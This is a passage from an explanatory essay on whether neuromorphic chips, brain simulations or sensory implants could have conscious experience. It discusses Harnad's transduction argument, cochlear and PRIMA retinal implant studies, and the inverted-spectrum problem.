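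In *Feasibility of a Personal Neuromorphic Emulation*, Tucker and Luu (2024) use "neuromorphic" for a copy of a person's mind that reproduces the organization of their brain. Both work for a company that makes equipment for recording brain activity. They argue that the mind is identical to the brain's constantly developing pattern of connections, that physics can describe this pattern completely as information, and that a sufficiently complex computer could therefore reconstruct the person's mind and experience.

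The last step doesn't follow from the others. A complete description of photosynthesis doesn't produce glucose, so Tucker and Luu need the further premise that minds, unlike glucose, consist of the information that describes them. Their opponents deny this premise. Tucker and Luu also discuss Geoffrey Hinton's difficulty about "mortal" computers, in which what the system has learned is inseparable from the hardware that learned it. An analogue chip can be mortal because connection strengths that suit the quirks of one chip may not work on another. Tucker and Luu reply that a detailed enough description would include the quirks. Such a description may make it possible to copy what a brain has learned, but it doesn't settle whether the copy has experience.

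A functionalist can still care about hardware. Someone who, like Kanai and Ma, is undecided about ordinary stored-program computers might be more confident about a chip in which each neuron is a separate circuit, because the part that plays the neuron's role is easier to identify. That would be a reason to prefer the chip as evidence, even if the software turned out to be just as good.

### Why a biological naturalist may still say no

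One of the biological naturalist's objections to software doesn't apply to a neuromorphic chip, because charge actually builds up in it. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current paths but would become more plausible as AI became more like a brain or a living thing. But none of these chips maintains itself or needs to. If BrainScaleS-2 loses power, it stops working but is undamaged when the power returns, whereas a neuron without energy soon begins to die.

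Block's main candidate for what may matter is the brain's mixture of electrical and chemical signals, so he might judge the devices differently. BrainScaleS-2 has only the electrical part. Wang's dopamine device has a primitive version of both, so it comes closer to Block's candidate, though it does far less than BrainScaleS-2.

Other writers doubt that silicon can match even the brain's abilities. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta argues that if the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency depends heavily on the properties of living cells, neuromorphic computing will have to merge with synthetic biology to match it. Stiefel and Coggan also call for hardware that imitates biology more closely than today's neuromorphic designs do. They point out that proteins that change shape, genes that switch on and off, and networks of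 molecules inside the cell all affect a neuron's output, and they speculate that large organic molecules might compute as efficiently as a brain.

These arguments are about cognition and energy, and they could be right even if experience depended only on organization. If living cells were the only practical way to get the brain's abilities into a small, efficient machine, functionalists would also have a reason to build with cells, though they would explain differently why the result was conscious. A biological naturalist needs the stronger claim that a less efficient chip with all the same abilities would still lack experience.

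### Which physics would have to be shared

Calling a machine "neuromorphic" doesn't establish that it shares the brain's relevant physics, because the word covers machines that have little in common. It refers to how Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2 organize their calculations and messages, but to how the voltages behave in BrainScaleS-2. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a computer as neuromorphic even though a proponent of IIT or a biological naturalist would consider it an ordinary digital machine.

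Even Mead's analogy doesn't distinguish neuromorphic chips from other chips. The exponential law applies to the transistors in every laptop, where engineers treat the current below threshold as a leak that wastes power. The laptop therefore shares this physics with neurons, but its computations don't rely on it. Anyone who thinks the exponential law matters to experience has to explain why it matters only when a circuit uses it.

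Ordinary plumbing can also carry out a neuron's steps physically. Some old urinals have a cistern that fills slowly from a tap and empties through a siphon when the water reaches a certain height. If the cistern also has a small hole, it adds up its inputs, leaks, fires at a threshold and resets, all through continuous physical changes and without calculation. Few people would think that it feels anything. It is only one unit, and a functionalist would want to know what billions of them could do if the water from one fed the next. A biological naturalist would say that the cistern has the wrong physics. But it has the same basic dynamics as the silicon neuron, so any advantage of the silicon neuron would have to come from electricity, which ordinary appliances such as toasters also use.

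Matching more of a neuron's physics wouldn't necessarily give a chip experiences. The beta cells of the pancreas, which release insulin, have membranes, ion channels and pumps. They fire action potentials, get energy from glucose and pass electric current directly to their neighbours. A cluster of them shares far more of a neuron's physics than any neuromorphic chip does, yet few people would expect it to have experiences. A biological naturalist can answer that living processes are necessary for experience but have to be organized as they are in a brain. The physics that chips share with neurons would then matter only if experience depended on it, and nobody has shown that experience depends on Mead's exponential or a capacitor's charge.

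## Artificial senses and the experiences they produce

Sensory implants take over part of the work of an eye or an ear. People who have them can describe what they experience, unlike the living cells that researchers have connected to artificial neurons.

Sensing begins with transduction, the conversion of light, sound or another physical influence into a signal. Rods and cones in the eye convert light, and hair cells in the ear convert vibrations. Early processing follows, as when the rest of the retina compares neighbouring points of the image and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Something in the brain then produces the experience of seeing or hearing. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether a program could produce that experience.

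### Harnad's furnace

In *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (1994), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a simulation cannot perform transduction, the conversion of physical energy such as light into signals. His examples are a simulated furnace, which gives off no heat, and a simulated light sensor, which turns numbers that stand for light into numbers that stand for signals without converting any light. He concludes that a simulated robot in a simulated world doesn't see, move or think, however accurate the program is.

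Harnad thinks a mind needs real sensing because otherwise its symbols would have no meaning of their own. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would only get from one meaningless symbol to another. In Harnad's view, a computer's symbols are in the same position until the system can pick out the things they refer to, for instance by producing "cat" when a cat is there. Picking things out in this way requires transduction, which isn't computation.

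Harnad doesn't believe that giving the computer a camera would make it think, any more than attaching sensors to a flight simulation would make it a real plane. Even if the camera worked, he says, only the whole machine would think, not the program inside it. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, adds that most of what happens throughout the brain is sensing and moving. He therefore doubts that a mind divides into a purely computational core and sensors and muscles at the edge, though he leaves the question to experiments.

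The comparison with a plane is weak because a plane has to push on real air, whereas most of the brain has no direct contact with light or sound. Everything behind the eye receives electrical and chemical signals, and a computer can also send and receive signals.

Harnad also suggests that people find a simulated mind more believable than a simulated furnace because anyone can check whether a furnace is warm, but only the subject can tell whether there is a feeling. He may be right about the psychology, but this privacy also means that nobody can check whether feeling is like heat. His 2012 claim is more cautious than the furnace example suggests. He says that feeling may depend on some physical dynamics, which needn't be biological, and that computationalists haven't ruled this out.

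### Experience without a working sense organ

People see things in dreams with their eyes closed, and many who go blind as adults still dream in pictures. Electrical stimulation of the brain can also produce visual experiences. In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin described a blind woman who saw spots of light when they stimulated her visual cortex through implanted electrodes. In 2020, Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues stimulated points on the visual cortex in sequence to trace letters, which both blind and sighted volunteers could recognize.

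A person can therefore have a visual experience while no transducer is working. This is a good reply to the simplest version of Harnad's argument, on which the lack of incoming light is enough to prevent a simulated visual system from seeing. However, it doesn't show that a program could have the experience, because the dreamers and volunteers all had living brains.

Harnad could answer that a dreamer's brain first learned to see from real light. People blind from birth usually report no visual images in their dreams, which supports this. But a brain simulation could copy the connections that earlier seeing shaped, and a functionalist would say that only the present connections matter.

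Harnad could also say that the important physical dynamics continue during sleep. The visual cortex contains maps in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the scene, and he expects such maps to be part of what makes cognition possible. A program can store the same map as numbers, but the computer's memory doesn't have to be laid out like the scene. This difference may matter, but an argument based on it would be about the inside of the brain rather than transduction.

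### From a microphone to the auditory nerve

The cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear, separates sounds by frequency. High-pitched sounds make the membrane near its entrance vibrate most, and low-pitched sounds travel further in. Hair cells along the membrane turn the vibrations into signals for the auditory nerve. In many deaf people the hair cells have died, but enough of the nerve survives for a cochlear implant to stimulate it directly.

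*Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience* (Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne, 2025) describes how a cochlear implant works. A microphone turns sound into a voltage, and a processor converts the voltage into numbers. A filter bank then divides the sound into frequency bands. The implant has 12 to 24 electrodes inside the cochlea, one for each band, and the processor sets the strength of each electrode's pulses according to the energy in its band. In the vowel of "father", for example, much of the energy lies around 700 and 1,100 Hz, so the electrodes for those bands produce strong pulses.

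A cochlear implant's microphone is a real transducer, as Harnad requires, but its filter bank is a calculation. It separates the frequencies in a sound numerically, whereas the cochlea does this with fluid and a vibrating membrane, and the user still hears. Computation can therefore replace a mechanical process in hearing if the rest of the system needs only a signal from that process.

The signal isn't the same as a healthy ear's, partly because an implant doesn't reach the far end of the cochlea. According to Dorman, Natale and Stohl (2026), in *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants*, scans of two patients showed that the deepest electrode of a 16.5 mm implant lay beside nerve cells that normally respond to 629 Hz. With a 28 mm implant, the figure was 390 Hz. Suppose that the lowest band is centred on 250 Hz. If pitch depended only on which nerve cells respond,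 the shorter implant would raise the sound by

log₂(629/250) ≈ 1.3 octaves

and the longer one by about 0.6 octaves.

Users report a shift, but a smaller one. Dennison, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech*, cite earlier tests in which people with short implants often said voices sounded like Mickey Mouse. They matched the sound by raising the pitch of a recorded voice by 10 to 80 Hz. For a man's voice at 120 Hz, even an 80 Hz increase is only about three-quarters of an octave. The timing of the pulses and the brain's adaptation to the implant probably explain some of the difference.

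### Silicon cochleas and retinas

Engineers have also built devices that copy the physical process more closely. In 1988, Richard Lyon and Carver Mead described a silicon cochlea, a chain of analogue filters on a chip. Each filter removes the highest remaining frequencies and passes the rest on, so a signal changes as it moves along the chain, much as a wave changes along the cochlea's membrane.

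Mead and Misha Mahowald built a silicon retina in the same period. Each point on the chip has a light sensor whose voltage rises with the logarithm of the brightness. A network of resistors averages the voltages of neighbouring points, and an amplifier outputs the difference between each point and this average. Suppose one side of an edge is twice as bright as the other. The difference in voltage across the edge is proportional to

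log 200 − log 100 = log 20 − log 10 = log 2

so it is the same in bright light as in light ten times dimmer. The human retina does something similar, which helps people recognize objects in both sun and shade.

A silicon retina replicates transduction and some early processing, because real light produces real signals in it. But few people would say that a silicon retina on a laboratory bench sees anything. Transduction is therefore not enough for experience, and dreams show that experience can occur without it.

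If a silicon cochlea replaced a cochlear implant's digital filter bank and sent exactly the same pulses to the auditory nerve, the user could not tell the difference. Functionalists and biological naturalists can agree that the user would hear the same thing, because the same living brain would be receiving the same signals.

### How an implant sounds

Dorman and colleagues summarize a survey in which 255 implant users in Hanover recalled how their implants had sounded just after doctors switched them on. About a third chose "computer-like", more than a quarter chose "metallic" or "Mickey Mouse-like", and about 20% chose "clear". After several years of use, about 66% called the sound clear, but only around a third did so without also choosing a word that suggested distortion.

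The sound may have become clearer, or the users may have got used to it and changed what they meant by "clear". Most of them could compare it only with their memories. Users who are deaf in only one ear can make a better comparison. Researchers play a recording to the implant and a modified version to the other ear, then adjust the modified version until the person says the two sound alike.

Comparisons between cochlear implants and vocoders show that sounds can convey much the same information but have very different qualities. A vocoder divides speech into frequency bands as an implant does, but uses the energy in each band to control the loudness of a noise or a pure tone. According to *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, people with normal hearing understand vocoded speech with fewer than eight bands about as well as implant users understand ordinary speech.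 But when implant users rated how similar a vocoder sounded to their implant, the average score out of 10 was 1.7 for the noise version and 2.9 for the tone version.

Even a single electrode doesn't produce a simple tone. Lazard, Marozeau and McDermott (2012), in *The Sound Sensation of Apical Electric Stimulation in Cochlear Implant Recipients*, asked five users to find a sound that matched the sensation from steady stimulation of the deepest electrode. On average, the best match was a complex sound with energy concentrated around 523 Hz. For three users, the matching sound's components didn't have the simple frequency ratios of a musical note.

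Dennison and colleagues studied 11 cochlear implant users who could hear with their other ear, three of them with a hearing aid. The researchers muffled recordings of speech and music, shifted their pitch or distorted them until they sounded as much like the implant as possible. On average, users rated the best match at 9.3 out of 10 for speech and 6.7 for music. One user rated both at 9.5, while another rated the best match for a piano melody at 0.

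The ratings measure how closely the researchers reproduced the sound of the implant, so the lower scores show that music through an implant was harder to imitate with ordinary sound, not that it was unpleasant. Several users, however, reported hearing a monotone instead of a melody. Listeners can recognize many speech sounds from the broad pattern of energy across the bands, but a melody depends on smaller differences in pitch. Middle C and the note a semitone above it are only about 16 Hz apart, so an implant may send both to the same electrode. An implant can therefore let someone follow a conversation while greatly changing how a familiar song sounds.

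### A retinal implant

The PRIMA implant is for people with geographic atrophy, a late form of age-related macular degeneration in which the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina die. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, and a pocket processor prepares the image. According to Retinal Physician's *Implant restores central vision in GA*, the glasses then project the image onto a chip under the retina using 880-nanometre near-infrared light. The chip is 2 mm square and works like a set of tiny solar cells, turning the light into currents that stimulate the surviving cells of the retina.

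Frank Holz of the University of Bonn and colleagues reported a trial of the system in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025). They measured how well participants could read letters on an eye chart with and without the glasses, 6 and 12 months after surgery. They scored vision in logMAR, where 0 is normal and higher numbers are worse. All participants began at 1.2 or worse, so they needed letters at least 10^1.2 ≈ 16 times the normal size.

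Surgeons implanted the chip in 38 people, and the researchers assessed 32 of them after 12 months, according to HealthDay's *AAO PRIMA implant and glasses improve visual acuity in geographic atrophy* (2025). Retinal Physician's *PRIMA implant shows clinical potential* reports that vision improved by a clinically meaningful amount in 26 of the 32 (81%). The average gain was 0.51 logMAR, or 25.5 letters on an eye chart, so people could read letters about a third of the size they had needed before. Average vision was still only about 20/400, which is very poor, but 84% said they used the device to read at home. Half of the 38 people had surgical complications, including holes in the retina and retinal detachment.

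The trial had no separate control group, and participants knew when they were using the device. The glasses can also magnify the image, so the gain doesn't measure the chip's resolution alone. Science Corporation, which developed PRIMA, helped to fund the trial (Ophthalmology Times, 2026). Still, the participants had lost the cells that normally detect light at the centre of their vision, and most could read better with an artificial replacement for those cells.

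Their artificial vision differed from normal sight. In an earlier study of five people with the implant, Daniel Palanker and colleagues (2020) reported that participants saw whitish-yellow patterns. The projected light is outside the normal visible range, so this colour must come from how the retina and brain respond to the currents. NZ Optics' *Implant restores sight in AMD trial* (2025) adds that participants in the larger trial needed rehabilitation to learn to interpret the signals.

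### What implants show about a simulated visual system

Schilling and Krauss think sensory implants support the view that experience doesn't depend on biological material. They argue that artificial components already take part in neural processing and that nothing suggests this disrupts experience. If consciousness can exist in a mixture of biological and artificial components, it is harder to claim that only biology can produce it.

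Existing implants replace parts that are not needed for consciousness. People who lose their hair cells or photoreceptors become deaf or blind, but they remain conscious and may still hear or see things in their dreams. Replacing those cells restores information to a brain that was already conscious.

| | Transduction | Early processing | Whatever yields experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural vision | Rods and cones | Retina | Living brain |
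| Cochlear implant | Microphone | Digital filter bank | Living brain |
| PRIMA | Camera, then a light-sensitive chip | Pocket processor, then surviving retinal cells | Living brain |
| Brain simulation with a camera | Camera | Program | Program, if anything |

Functionalists expect an implant to work because it sends the brain useful signals. Biological naturalists can expect the same because the brain is alive. IIT's proponents can say that the retina sends signals to the brain but receives very little back, so it probably lies outside the conscious system. The success of implants therefore doesn't favour any of these views over the others.

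Implants count against the idea that a sense can work only with its original living parts. They also partly answer Harnad's doubt about separating the sensors from the rest of the system, since surgeons can make that separation at the edge of the nervous system. But they don't show that everything further in could be a program, because even stimulation of the visual cortex, which bypasses the eye completely, still relies on the cortex.

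Even if a simulated visual system had a real camera and excellent early processing, it would still be an open question whether calculating the activity of the remaining neurons would produce an experience. Schilling and Krauss make a similar point about a brain in a vat that receives simulated signals. They accept that this thought experiment is about where a conscious brain gets its input, and can't by itself show that a simulation would be conscious.

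### Whether a simulation would see the same red

A full brain simulation would call tomatoes red, but even if it had experiences, red might not look to it as it does to us. John Locke raised this possibility about people in the seventeenth century. Two people might use colour words in the same way even if a violet looked to one as a marigold looked to the other. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum.

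A simple model shows why such a difference could be hard to detect. Let r be how red a colour looks, with negative values for green, y how yellow it looks, with negative values for blue, and l how light it looks. The difference between two colours is

d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (l₁ − l₂)²)

If one person's experience of every colour has the opposite sign of r from another's, d is the same for both. For example, r values of 0.8 and −0.5 are 1.3 apart, and so are −0.8 and 0.5. The two people would therefore agree about which colours look alike.

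Human colour experience is less symmetrical than this. Light red looks pink, which many people regard as a colour of its own, whereas light green just looks like a kind of green. The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued that such asymmetries would make an inversion detectable in a person. This is a good reason to doubt that an undetectable inversion is possible in humans, but it doesn't rule one out in a creature whose colour experience is more symmetrical.

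According to Chalmers and to Kanai and Ma, a simulation with the same causal organization as a person would see the same red. But using colour words in the same way as a person wouldn't guarantee that it did. Similarly, people understand speech equally well through a vocoder and a cochlear implant, even though the two sound very different.

Like Schwitzgebel, Harnad isn't persuaded by Chalmers's switching experiment. He thinks the switch might even turn feeling off without the person being able to say so. Someone unconvinced by Chalmers's argument can therefore accept that a simulation is conscious and still doubt that its experience of red is like ours.

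According to IIT, the answer depends on the hardware. An ordinary computer running the simulation would contain no single subject to see red. A machine whose parts were physically connected like a brain's might see a red close to ours. A highly integrated machine with a different layout might have some other experience, perhaps unlike any human colour, and still say "red". IIT therefore allows functionally identical systems to have different experiences, which Chalmers rules out.

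A perfectly symmetrical creature would be a problem for both theories. Suppose its states for red and green were mirror images, and no memory, emotion or other connection distinguished them. The two states would then have the same causal organization and the same cause-effect structure apart from the labels. Both theories would imply that red and green looked the same to the creature, even though it could tell them apart. Supporters of the theories could reply that no creature could tell two colours apart without some asymmetry between them, but they would have to show this.

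People who are deaf in one ear and have an implant there can compare artificial hearing with natural hearing directly. They notice a difference because the implant and the healthy ear send different signals to the brain. An artificial visual cortex that sent exactly the original signals would give the person no difference to report, so the same method wouldn't settle whether a simulation sees red as we do.
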